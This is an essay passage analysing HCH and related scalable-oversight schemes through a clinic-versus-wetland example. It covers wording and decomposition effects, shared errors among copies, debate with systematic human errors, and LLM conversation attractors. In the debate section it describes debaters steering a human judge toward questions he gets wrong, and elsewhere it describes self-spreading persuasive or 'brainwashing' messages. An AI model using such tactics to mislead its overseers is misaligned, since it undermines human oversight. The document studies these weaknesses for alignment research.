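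Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this by giving 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. All the doctors knew that the woman had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100%. On average, those with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The longer list also cut the probability of gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

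A second experiment was closer to HCH, because each person judged only one part. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and assigned each of them one of four outcomes. The average probabilities were:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
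| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

These add up to 164%. Suppose Hugh got these answers from four copies and wanted to know the chance that the patient would die within a year. Adding the first two gives 40%. Scaling all four down to total 100% before adding the first two gives 24%. Adding the last two gives an impossible 124% chance that the patient would survive the year.

Splitting the question into two opposites gave much more consistent answers. Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students how likely the patient was to survive his stay in hospital, and another how likely he was to die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. People seem to neglect alternatives that aren't spelled out, rather than simply exaggerate the probability of whatever they are asked about.

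The list can also change decisions. In a last experiment, 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. The text said that many diagnoses were possible. When it named only sinusitis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four other diagnoses.

Unpacking doesn't always push answers in the same direction, which makes it hard for Hugh to correct for. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 first-year students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old, hated some types of pets. The average answer was 56.2 out of 100 when the questions gave no example, 57.3 when they gave a typical one, such as tarantulas, and 44.6 when they gave an unlikely one, such as horses. Students who had only memorised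 the unlikely examples beforehand gave an average of 55.0, so the example had an effect only when it was part of the question.

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern and concluded that support theory, as it stood, could not explain it. They proposed that people think of a category's typical members, and that an atypical example displaces these. The mix of examples also affects the judgment. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, ran four experiments with 1,115 participants and found that people judged a trip to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" more likely than one to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city".

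If Hugh splits A by listing the likely uses of a clinic, such as injuries, births and vaccinations, the copies may therefore become more confident that people would use it. They may become less confident if he lists the ways a clinic can end up empty. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. Hugh could adopt this rule, but he would still have to decide what counts as a similar level of detail and which examples to use.

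### When does splitting a question improve the answer?

Hugh might accept some disagreement between decompositions if splitting a question improved the answers, as it sometimes does for factual estimates. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) describe earlier research on questions such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. One could estimate this directly or multiply the number of cameras by the number of packs per camera.

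MacGregor and Armstrong expected this method to help only when the answer was extreme and highly uncertain. They reanalysed two published studies and found that it had improved accuracy on nine problems of that kind but not on six others. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems, and the method again helped where the answer was extreme and uncertain.

Splitting a question can also make answers more repeatable. In two experiments with business students, *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* compared direct answers to 32 general knowledge questions with answers built up from conditional probabilities, which are probabilities estimated on the assumption that some related event has or hasn't happened. The students answered more than once, and the built-up answers were more accurate and more consistent from one occasion to the next.

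The errors in the parts may not cancel out, though. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. If Hugh overestimates both the number of cameras and the packs per camera by a factor of two, his answer is four times too high, whereas overestimating one and underestimating the other by that factor would leave it exactly right. Copies who start from the same state are likely to err in the same direction.

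Forecasters often multiply probabilities in this way. The review *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* cites several writers who argue that doing so reliably underestimates how likely events are. This can happen when people treat the steps as independent. Suppose an event requires ten steps, and each has an 80% chance when considered alone. If the steps are independent, the event has an 11% chance. But if each step after the first becomes 95% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance is about 50%.

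All of this concerns accuracy, which nobody can measure for a question of value like B. Two decompositions can also disagree even when both are more accurate than a direct estimate.

### How one could test for disagreement

The research organisation Ought calls work "factored cognition" when people divide it into small pieces so that nobody has to see the whole problem. To test whether the decomposition changes the verdict, a researcher would put the same question through several decompositions and repeat each one many times. Without the repeats, ordinary randomness can hide the effect.

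In the clinic example, a tree that splits the question and one that doesn't would return the same verdict about 52% of the time. But two runs of the tree that splits it would agree only 51% of the time, so comparing one run of each tree reveals almost nothing. The researcher has to compare how often each tree returns "clinic", and would need about 300 runs of each to have a good chance of telling a rate of 1/3 from one of 4/9. That would be hard with human participants but is easy with language models in place of the copies. Tests that only check whether a divided group can solve problems with known answers don't measure this effect.

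### What if the copies send back more than a verdict?

Much of the problem arises because the copies answer only yes or no. Hugh's copies can write up to a gigabyte, so he can ask for more detail. Suppose he asks a copy how likely each combination of answers is, and it gives a probability of 1/3 that both A and B hold, 1/3 that only A holds and 1/3 that only B holds. The probability that both hold is then the same as when one copy considers the whole question.

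Hugh can also reach 1/3 in two steps. He asks one copy for the probability of A, and it answers 2/3. He then asks another for the probability of B given A. B holds in one of the two pictures in which A holds, so this copy answers 1/2, and 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The separate probabilities of A and B would not have been enough, because when both are 2/3, P(A and B) can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3.

This also avoids List and Pettit's theorem, which covers yes/no judgments, not degrees of confidence. If every copy assigns coherent probabilities to all the combinations, the average of those probabilities is also coherent.

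However, the copies have to know how much their own answers might have varied. A copy who pictures a small clinic is sure of A. He will return 2/3 only if he notices that the file doesn't mention the clinic's size and that he could easily have pictured something else. Hugh could instead ask each of 1,001 copies about both A and B and count the combinations of answers. But each copy would then think about the two parts together, so Hugh would in effect have stopped splitting the question.

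Probabilities also suit factual questions better than normative ones. List remarks that yes/no judgments are a more plausible model for normative propositions than for factual ones. A two-thirds chance that people will use the clinic has a clear meaning, but a two-thirds chance that its benefit outweighs the loss of the wetland might mean that Hugh is unsure of the facts, that he is unsure what matters, or that two-thirds of his copies say yes.

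Reasons can be more useful than probabilities. If the copies explain their answers, Hugh will notice that some assumed a small clinic and others a large one, and he can then specify the size in both subquestions. The answer is now "wetland" for a small or large clinic and "clinic" for a medium one, whether or not he splits the question. The fund would learn much more from this than from a probability of 1/3. Specifying the size works because the copies disagreed about a missing fact. If they had disagreed because some felt hopeful and others gloomy, Hugh could not resolve the disagreement by adding a fact.

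The messages can also get very long. Giving the probabilities of all combinations of n yes/no answers takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is 3 for two subquestions and 1,023 for ten. At one byte per number, about thirty subquestions would fill a gigabyte. A good explanation can be much shorter, since "it depends on the size of the clinic" replaces a whole table. But somebody has to compare the parts to find that explanation, and HCH is supposed to handle questions with too many parts for any one copy to compare.

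### Asking how to split the question

Hugh can also ask a copy which decomposition is best. For the clinic, a good answer is to keep the question whole, because one copy can easily think about A and B together, and splitting them can lead to approval of a clinic that nobody had in mind. Copies who think about this for a while may well all recommend that, and then the choice of decomposition causes no further trouble.

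Suppose they disagree, with 60% recommending separate majority votes on A and B and 40% recommending a majority vote on the whole question. If Hugh follows the advice of one copy, the tree returns "clinic" about 60% of the time. If he follows the majority of 1,001 copies, it returns "clinic" almost every time. In both cases, what happens to the wetland depends on the copies' opinions about method, although only a third of them would favour the clinic if Hugh asked them directly.

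Copies can also differ in how they split the question of which method of splitting to use. One might ask which method is more thorough and which is less likely to combine answers that don't fit together, while another might ask for the best case for each method. A depth budget ends this regress, but the copies at the bottom then have to choose a method without consulting anybody. For a factual question, Hugh could test the methods on similar questions whose answers he knows. For a question of value that is small enough for one copy to consider whole, he could compare the methods' answers with that copy's answer. If the question is too large for that, and he finds no fault with either of two decompositions, he has no third answer to compare them with.

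## How much depends on the human's starting state and the rules of the tree?

The decomposition Hugh prefers may depend on the day he is copied. If he has just spent an afternoon with a sick friend or finished a book about vanishing birds, every copy in the tree remembers it. Defining HCH therefore requires choosing a moment at which to copy Hugh, but the equation J = R[J] doesn't specify that moment or the copies' working conditions.

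### What the rules still have to settle

One such condition is how long each copy may think. Christiano's essay on considered judgment allows a few days, while Ought allows 15 minutes. Christiano guessed that ten levels of one-day copies could get from no calculus to general relativity. Slepnev replied in the comments on his post that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* also treats a limit of one cumulative day per copy as a possible bottleneck.

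Copies can partly make up for a short time limit by leaving notes. In what Ought calls iteration, each worker receives the question, the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's partial answer. But the next worker needs time to read the notes. At 250 words a minute, reading 3,750 words would take all of a 15-minute limit and leave no time to think.

The rules must also specify what happens to the clock while Hugh waits for replies. Ought considers three options. The first is to pause the clock, which gives Hugh extra time to think. The second, which Ought prefers, is to hand his work to a fresh copy after each question. This avoids the extra time, but the new copy knows only what is in the notes. The third is for Hugh to write a simple program in advance that combines the replies. In the clinic case, the program might return "clinic" if the answers to A and B are both yes, and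 Hugh would have no chance to notice that the copies had pictured different clinics.

The limit on message size may matter less than the limit on Hugh's time. A gigabyte holds about 170 million words, which would take him more than a year to read without sleeping, so he usually runs out of time long before he could finish the file. Ought gets around the time limit with pointers, links to data that a copy can open or pass on unopened. Without them, the tree couldn't sort a list of a million items, because nobody could send the list to the first worker.

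### One answer or a conversation?

In weak HCH, each copy answers once and disappears. In strong HCH, Hugh can ask the same copy another question and include pointers to copies in his messages.

Suppose the copy at B answers only "yes". In strong HCH, Hugh can ask that copy what size of clinic he had in mind. In weak HCH, Hugh can only ask a new copy, who may picture a different clinic. Hugh could have avoided this problem if he had thought to ask for an explanation from the start. So the same Hugh could return "clinic" under one set of rules and "wetland" under the other.

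The rules also affect which problems a tree can solve. *weak HCH accesses EXP* shows how weak HCH can solve any problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. To find out what the computer does at step i, a copy asks another copy what the computer did at step i − 1, and so on back to the start. Each message must include the step number, which is short enough to write down for problems in EXP. The same post lists strong HCH under R, the larger class of all problems a computer can solve, however long it takes. These results assume a human who follows the procedure without mistakes, and they concern problems that have right answers, so they don't help us decide which tree to trust about the wetland.

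Anyone who tries to build strong HCH with real people also has to replace the saved copies, because, as Ought points out, nobody can store a person's state of mind and resume it several times. Its solution is to give a different worker the written record of the conversation and accept that anything the first worker didn't write down is lost.

### One mood in every copy

A crowd of different people can average out their moods, but a crowd of Hughs cannot. Suppose the copies estimate how many patients the clinic would see each week, and Hugh averages their estimates. Part of each copy's error comes from the starting state and is the same for all of them. The rest varies independently from copy to copy. The variance of the average, which measures how widely it would scatter if somebody repeated all this with Hugh copied on different days, is

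variance = shared part + independent part / n

where n is the number of copies. If the shared part is 1 and the independent part is 9, the variance is 10 for one copy, 2 for nine copies and 1.01 for 900. No number of copies can bring it below 1. If 900 different people made the estimates, each in a mood of their own, both parts would average out and the variance would be about 0.01. Real crowds do worse than this because people read the same newspapers and share many assumptions.

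Rerunning the tree from the same state won't reveal the shared part, since it is the same every time. Detecting it requires copying Hugh on several days, which would also reduce the problem. With 100 copies from each of nine days, and moods that vary independently from day to day, the variance is 1/9 + 9/900, or about 0.12. Mistakes Hugh makes every day would remain.

A tree can also magnify a shared error, because the error enters at every level. Suppose each copy adopts the reply from the level below 90% of the time, and his mood raises his chance of saying yes by one percentage point. The root's mood adds one point to the root's chance of saying yes, the mood of the copy below adds another 0.9 points, the next adds 0.81, and in a very deep chain the total is ten points. If the chain consisted of different people, whose moods were as likely to push them towards no as towards yes, the pushes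 would partly cancel, and the typical total would be only about 2.3 points.

Caching could make even the independent part shared. Ought mentions this technique, which saves work by storing each answer and reusing it whenever the same question comes up again. If Hugh then asks 1,001 copies question B in the same words, he gets the first copy's answer 1,001 times, and his majority vote reflects only that copy's opinion.

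### Errors in unknown places

Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a way to make debate withstand mistakes that people repeat whenever they hear the same question. It assumes the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones.

In his protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may pick a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ and replace the human's answers to them with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

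For example, suppose μ consists of 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can rewrite ten answers. If Alice's case needs a yes to both A and B, he can defeat it by changing one answer. But if 21 separate questions each provide evidence for her claim, and she needs only a majority of them, she still has 11 after Bob has rewritten ten.

Much depends on whether μ represents the questions people ordinarily get or the questions that trained debaters actually ask. Irving warns that these may be very different. Debaters might steer towards strange questions that the human nearly always gets wrong, even if he is nearly always right in ordinary life. Researchers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they would still be assuming that the human answers most of them correctly.

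Bob's set may also be far too large to write down in practice. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking him about each question as it comes up. The protocol would also test Cliff on questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would need to have planned for a great many questions in advance, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid this.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε when many important questions have no known answers to check the human against. He also gave an example that replaces the human with a perfect oracle for whether computer programs eventually stop. If μ covers all programs equally, the answers relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could rewrite every relevant answer. Irving replied that in some cases a larger team of experts with more time could give more accurate answers,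 which would help to estimate ε if μ were known. Otherwise, he suggested raising ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lowering it a little. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what the system can tolerate rather than by what is safe.

Neither method works well for defining Hugh's values. A team of experts might correct his estimate of patient numbers, but on question B they would bring their own values. Hugh could take more time, but that would be a tree with different rules, and somebody would have to explain why its answer counts as the correct one.

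Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, wanted a richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or under someone's influence, and some of these conditions push their mistakes in a predictable direction. In HCH, such a condition could affect every copy, and the copies might then make errors across a whole subject, such as wetlands.

### Messages that reproduce themselves

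Even a small error can spread if it affects what the copies write to one another. An attractor is a set of messages such that a human who receives one tends to send another from the set. Attractors can occur in a finite tree with exactly one solution. A depth budget ensures that the questions end, but the copies who answer them may already have picked up the pattern from the questions.

Some critics of HCH argue that the attractors to worry about are ones that repair themselves. The brainwashing text that Slepnev imagined would make a poor attractor if one small change stopped it working. A sad letter is more robust, because somebody who reads a slightly less sad letter may still write a sad one back. On this view, the most persistent patterns are exaggerated forms of ordinary human behaviour, such as a way of framing the problem, an appealing conspiracy theory, a joke that people can't resist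 passing on or a persuasive argument for working on something else.

The effect of such a pattern depends on the depth of the tree. If each copy passes it up 90% of the time, it survives ten levels about 35% of the time; at 99%, it survives about 90% of the time. The pattern can also multiply on the way down. If each affected copy asks ten questions and the pattern gets into two of them on average, it reaches about a thousand copies on the tenth level.

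Patterns that last this long survive because they appeal to people, largely regardless of whether they are true. A habit of careful reasoning might spread the same way, but the critics see no reason to expect any single habit to work for every question.

They also think HCH is worse off in this respect than a community of different people. Every copy in the tree has the same psychology, so an argument that fools one will probably fool the others. The copies also pass on only what they write, whereas Hugh wakes up each day with his whole memory, including doubts he never put into words.

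This is worrying for philosophical questions. Suppose somebody copies Hugh while he is stuck in an unproductive way of thinking about nature. The copies will tend to frame subquestions and interpret replies in the same way. Hugh may know about this danger and ask for arguments that could change his mind, but a very wide search will tend to turn up whatever he finds most gripping, which may not be true. His conclusion would then be a matter of philosophical luck, because it would depend on where he started and which arguments reached him.

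Defenders of HCH reasonably reply that human research has the same faults. If researchers could eventually work out how to align AI, a sufficiently reliable imitation of them should do so too. If the imitation would end up in a strange attractor, the researchers probably would as well.

The critics accept that ordinary human thought has attractors too, but argue that a real research community has more varied members, each of whom remembers far more than a copy can write down. The tree's copies are also under pressure to return something that looks like an answer. The defenders think much of this can be fixed. Hugh can ask for "the most useful thoughts so far" instead of an answer, the copies can have longer to read, and the tree can contain many different people. These changes are sensible for a tree that gives advice about AI, but a tree containing many people no longer defines what Hugh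 in particular values. If Hugh's own reflection is just as subject to luck, HCH is no worse than the alternative, but we still don't know which of his possible conclusions to use.

Ought describes two tools that might help. One lets a copy inspect the whole tree as data, so he might notice the same odd phrase in hundreds of messages. The other hides a message behind pointers and lets many copies each examine a little of it, so that no copy reads all of a message that might mislead him. But the inspector is also Hugh, so he may find the odd phrase reasonable, and a misleading idea might survive being taken apart and put back together.

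### The same process in parallel worlds

Nobody can copy Hugh on two different days and compare the resulting trees, but researchers have run the same social process several times to see whether it ends the same way. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

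The same song did better in some worlds than in others. The best songs, judged by their popularity among people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. In one experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In another, they appeared in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made the results even less predictable.

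A follow-up, *Leading the Herd astray*, changed the starting state directly. In another online market, with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the songs' apparent popularity for some of them. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) used the same method for political opinions. In the first experiment, 2,271 Democrats and Republicans gave their views on 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the ten worlds, the colour of each statement showed which party had been more likely to agree with it so far. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more favourable than Republicans in some worlds and less favourable in others.

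The first few people had a large influence. In the eight worlds with colours, the gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The gap in the worlds without colours, where people answered independently, correlated at only 0.18 with the results. The accidents of the first ten answers therefore accounted for about 45% of the variation, and the issue's own appeal to each party for about 3%. Macy and colleagues concluded that a difference in intrinsic appeal has to be strong relative to social influence, or a few early answers can reverse the outcome.

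These experiments show that random early differences can decide an outcome when people's own preferences are weak, but they differ from HCH in several ways. The participants were different people who answered one after another. They saw only a count or a colour, without reasons, and could not talk to one another. Macy and colleagues also chose issues on which people had little existing opinion, and deliberately reminded participants of their party. Hugh's copies face no such partisan pressure. They can explain themselves at length, and he can reject a bad explanation. But reasons can be more persuasive than a number, and Macy and colleagues thought that social influence would have been much stronger if participants could chat.

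A closer test would give dozens of comparable groups the same hard question and briefing, let each group deliberate for several days, and see how often they agreed. Half the groups could first read about hospitals and the other half about birds, which would separate the effect of the starting state from that of chance.

### Language models that talk to themselves

Researchers can have exact copies of a language model talk to each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. In some debates, one copy of a model supported a proposal and another copy opposed it. Ko and Geiping represented each reply's content and style as a list of 384 numbers, subtracted the average for its topic, and tracked how the replies changed.

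The conversations started out alike, then separated as each model's copies moved towards their own region. Much the same happened when neutral roles replaced the opposing ones, and when some of the debates were repeated with different random seeds. In debates between two different models, some models had more influence than others. Other models took on traits of Claude Haiku, such as its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

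One of Ko and Geiping's statistics is weaker evidence than it looks. For each model, it divides the average squared distance between that model's final replies and the nearest other model's by the spread of the model's own final replies. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score can never be below 1, because the distance between two sets of points includes the spread within each set. Two identical sets would score 2. The eight models in their table scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and four of them scored below 2. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence that the regions exist.

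Ko and Geiping also describe a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to little more than symbols. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Even in tests where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached this state within 50 turns. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's positive tendencies. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 replies.

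The informal study *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026) ran 30-turn conversations from five open-ended prompts and found that other models end up in different places. Copies of GPT-5.2 usually began to design systems and procedures. When the prompt was about climbing, they ended up repeating a line about gym grades. In another run, a system prompt told them to talk as a person would and not to design frameworks or decision trees. They began with a natural conversation about being busy but not satisfied, and by turn 22 they had built a branching decision procedure. This resembles the self-repair that critics of HCH describe, although it is only one conversation. But when the prohibition was combined with a fixed topic, the copies stayed on climbing in all three runs.

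The study also compared versions of OLMo from different stages of training, which its developers publish. At one early stage, all five conversations got stuck repeating the same text word for word. After the next stage, the conversations were much more varied, and late in the final stage, four out of five consisted of short, meditative phrases. The released model had no single attractor. What the copies drifted towards therefore depended on the model's state when it was copied, and the critics expect the same of copies of Hugh.

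But most of these conversations gave the models nothing to work out, whereas Hugh's copies have a question to answer and can stop once they have answered it. The models also saw the entire conversation at every turn, so a pattern could build up. Each copy in weak HCH starts afresh and sees only one question and the replies to his own subquestions. Companies also train these models to be agreeable assistants, which may explain why two of them keep thanking each other. People sometimes struggle to end a phone call, but they rarely exchange goodbyes for a dozen turns.

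Strong HCH is more like these experiments because two copies of Hugh can keep writing to each other and build up a shared history. A depth budget does not limit this, since more messages between the same two copies don't add levels to the tree. The rules for strong HCH would therefore also have to specify how long a conversation may last, and a different limit might lead to a different verdict.

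## Can a distribution of answers serve in place of a single verdict?

If Hugh favours the clinic under one wording and the wetland under another, the fund could take all the tree's possible answers, with their probabilities, as the output. It would learn, for example, that the tree returns "clinic" 55% of the time, rather than just that it returned "clinic" today. This keeps information that a single verdict omits, such as whether Hugh's copies were nearly unanimous. But the fund still has to decide what to do with the money, and the 55% may depend on somebody's choice.

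### Where do the probabilities come from?

When Hugh, the rules and the question's wording are fixed, the probability of each verdict comes from randomness. Anyone who could run the tree enough times could measure the distribution by counting verdicts, and two people who did this would agree.

Different wordings, decompositions and starting states don't come with probabilities. Suppose the tree returns "clinic" 80% of the time under the lives wording and 30% of the time under the habitat wording. To combine these figures, somebody has to give the lives wording a weight w between 0 and 1, and the habitat wording the remaining 1 − w. The combined probability is

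P(clinic) = 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.5w

Equal weights give 55%, while weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give 45%. The more likely verdict switches when w, the weight on the 80% figure, passes 0.4, even though no copy has changed his answer. Running the tree more times would measure the 80% and the 30% more precisely, but it would not help determine w.

Equal weights are not neutral, because they depend on what one counts. The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* gives van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1. Half the cubes have sides shorter than ½ if all side lengths are equally likely, but only a quarter do if all face areas are equally likely. Similarly, if every wording on Hugh's list counts equally, kinds of wording with more versions on the list have more influence.

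One could instead weight each wording by how often people use it. The weights would then have a factual basis, but they would depend on who writes to Hugh, so a campaign group could change them by sending more letters.

Combining evaluations with weights that differ from option to option can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to put one option above another if every evaluation does. Szabo and Modgil (2026) show this in *Accounting for Context*, which studies agents that combine the evaluations of several moral theories. They argue that the combination should take context into account because consequentialist theories, for example, assume that an agent can accurately predict the effects of its actions. They regard the Pareto violation as a variation of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

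Hugh's copies could produce such a reversal too. Suppose they rate the clinic at 80 and the wetland at 70 under the lives wording, and the clinic at 40 and the wetland at 30 under the habitat wording. The clinic is ahead under both wordings. But if nine in ten ratings of the clinic come from the habitat wording, and nine in ten ratings of the wetland come from the lives wording, the clinic averages 44 and the wetland 66.

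### One number or a range?

Someone who refuses to choose w can still report that the probability of "clinic" is between 30% and 80%. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends such ranges for beliefs in general. If the evidence doesn't single out one set of probabilities, a person can keep several and follow a rule called "maximality", which prefers one action to another only if the first has higher expected utility under all of them.

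One objection is that refusing to average the numbers in the range wastes information, because people usually find some of them more plausible than others. The essay replies that the number a person would give if forced to pick one need not be what he believes, and that averaging also loses information, because it hides the fact that he had no good reason to settle on one weighting. That fact matters in HCH. A tree that returns "clinic" 55% of the time under every wording has the same average as one that returns it 80% of the time under one wording and 30% under another, but the fund can influence only the second tree's verdict by rewording the question.

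Defenders of precise numbers also point out that forecasters who give exact probabilities for geopolitical events do better than chance. The essay accepts this but doubts that it tells us how precise to be about very different questions. For question B, whether the clinic's benefit outweighs the loss of the wetland, there seems to be no such record, since no later event will show whether 55% was a better answer than 45%.

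A third complaint is that maximality permits too much. If w can be anything from 0 to 1, neither project beats the other under every weighting, so the fund may choose either. The essay suggests then choosing on other grounds, such as moral duties that don't depend on total consequences. This could help a fund that has promised a village a clinic. It helps less if HCH is supposed to define everything Hugh values, because his copies should already have taken the promise into account.

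Anyone who reports a range must also decide which question wordings are fair enough to set its endpoints. According to the essay, these endpoints are somewhat arbitrary, but less so than a single number.

### Marking more than one answer as correct

People who test language models have faced a similar choice when a question has more than one right answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may recognise a fond name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may think of a slur from the Second World War. Testers have usually combined the answers of several human raters into one "gold label" and marked everything else wrong. The paper proposes accepting any answer that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. In its simulation,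 gold labels underestimated how well models performed, and the error grew with the share of questions that had several right answers.

A tester who applied this to an imitation of Hugh would accept both "clinic" and "wetland". But an imitation that always returned "clinic" would then get full marks, even if Hugh returned it only 55% of the time.

Other researchers had already trained models on "soft labels", which record how often raters gave each answer. Guerdan and colleagues objected that this method assumes that the raters resemble the people who will use the model and that none of the variation comes from mistakes. They also describe a system by Gordon and colleagues that predicts how each person in a population would answer and then takes a weighted average. The evaluator chooses the weights, which is openly a normative choice. Anyone who combines Hugh's wordings makes the same kind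 of choice, even if they don't say so.

### A third option that no copy chooses

Suppose the fund can also split the money between a smaller clinic and part of the wetland. Every copy, under either wording, would rather have one whole project, so "split" never appears among the answers. Each copy gives 100 points to the project he prefers and 20 to the other. His score for the split depends on what each half of the money buys. He gives it 10 if the halves buy an unfinished building and a marsh too small for the birds, but 70 if they buy a clinic that opens on weekdays and enough wetland to protect the main nesting ground.

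The table shows what six rules do with these answers when both wordings have equal weight.

| Rule | If the split scores 10 | If the split scores 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one answer at random | clinic 55%, wetland 45% | clinic 55%, wetland 45% |
| Take the most common answer | clinic | clinic |
| Average the copies' answers | split | split |
| Average the copies' scores | clinic | split |
| Let delegates bargain | clinic | split |
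| Accept only what holds under both wordings | clinic or wetland, but not the split | clinic or wetland, but not the split |

Drawing an answer at random gives every answer its share of influence. It also makes the exact weights less important, since lowering w from 0.5 to 0.3 only lowers the clinic's chance from 55% to 45%. But if one copy in a thousand recommends something terrible, the fund will do it about once in a thousand draws. And if a draw settles what Hugh values, his values depend partly on luck.

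Choosing the most common answer avoids the terrible recommendation, but the result depends on how finely the copies divide their answers. If those who favour the clinic also name a site, and three sites are equally popular, each gets about 18% and the wetland wins with 45%. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, raise a similar objection to always following the moral theory one finds most likely. Someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, but divides that confidence equally among ten versions of it, gives each version 9%, so he would have to follow egoism if he gave it the remaining 10%.

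To average the answers themselves, Hugh could ask each copy what percentage of the money should go to the clinic. Every copy says 0 or 100. If half give each answer, the mean is 50, which amounts to the split, even if every copy considers the split the worst option.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a flood that threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Two moral views disagree about which shaft to block with bricks, but if half the bricks went to each shaft, all the animals would die. Kaczmarek and colleagues still think it right to divide a donation between two charities that don't interfere with each other. So the mean answer can be reasonable when half the money does about half the good.

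Averaging the scores avoids the worst of this. The clinic gets 64 points on average and the wetland 56, so the split wins only if it averages above 64. But this method assumes that a point means the same to every copy. A copy who has just read about a dying habitat may mean more by 100 points than one who has read about a building project. An upper limit on scores would prevent a single copy from deciding the result by writing "one billion", but copies who find the choice trivial might then count as much as those who find it agonising.

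### Letting the answers bargain

Bostrom (2009) sketched another approach, in which each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely one thinks the theory is. He called this a metaphor and admitted that it was somewhat underdetermined. In Newberry and Ord's preferred version, the delegates negotiate as if one vote drawn at random would decide the outcome, which gives even a large majority a reason to offer the minority something. The option with the most votes actually wins.

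Newberry and Ord show how much the rule matters with the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She gives 40% credence to a moral view that permits only the pork pie, 30% to one that permits only linguine with clams, and 10% to one that permits only lentil curry. The remaining 20% goes to a view that forbids pork and permits either of the other dishes. If she follows the view she finds most credible, she orders the pie. If she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

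For HCH, each wording could have a delegate who represents its copies' average scores. The lives wording gives the clinic 84 points and the wetland 36, and the habitat wording gives them 44 and 76. In the proposal by Kaczmarek and colleagues, each delegate owns a share of the money in proportion to its weight. If these two don't agree, each spends its half of the money on its favourite project, which produces the split. They agree on another option only if both gain from it. If several options would benefit both, they choose the one with the largest product of gains, a solution from the mathematician John Nash.

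If the split scores 10, the product for the clinic is (84 − 10) × (44 − 10) = 2,516, and for the wetland it is (36 − 10) × (76 − 10) = 1,716, so they build the clinic. If the split scores 70, either project would leave one delegate worse off, so they keep the split. The delegates don't need a common scale, because multiplying all of one delegate's scores by ten would multiply both products by ten.

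The details still affect the outcome. If the delegates could also agree on a lottery when the split scores 10, they would do slightly better by giving the clinic a 76% chance and the wetland 24%. Majority votes can also go in a circle, with the clinic beating the wetland, the wetland beating the split and the split beating the clinic. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that fully specifying their parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

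### Should the fund hedge?

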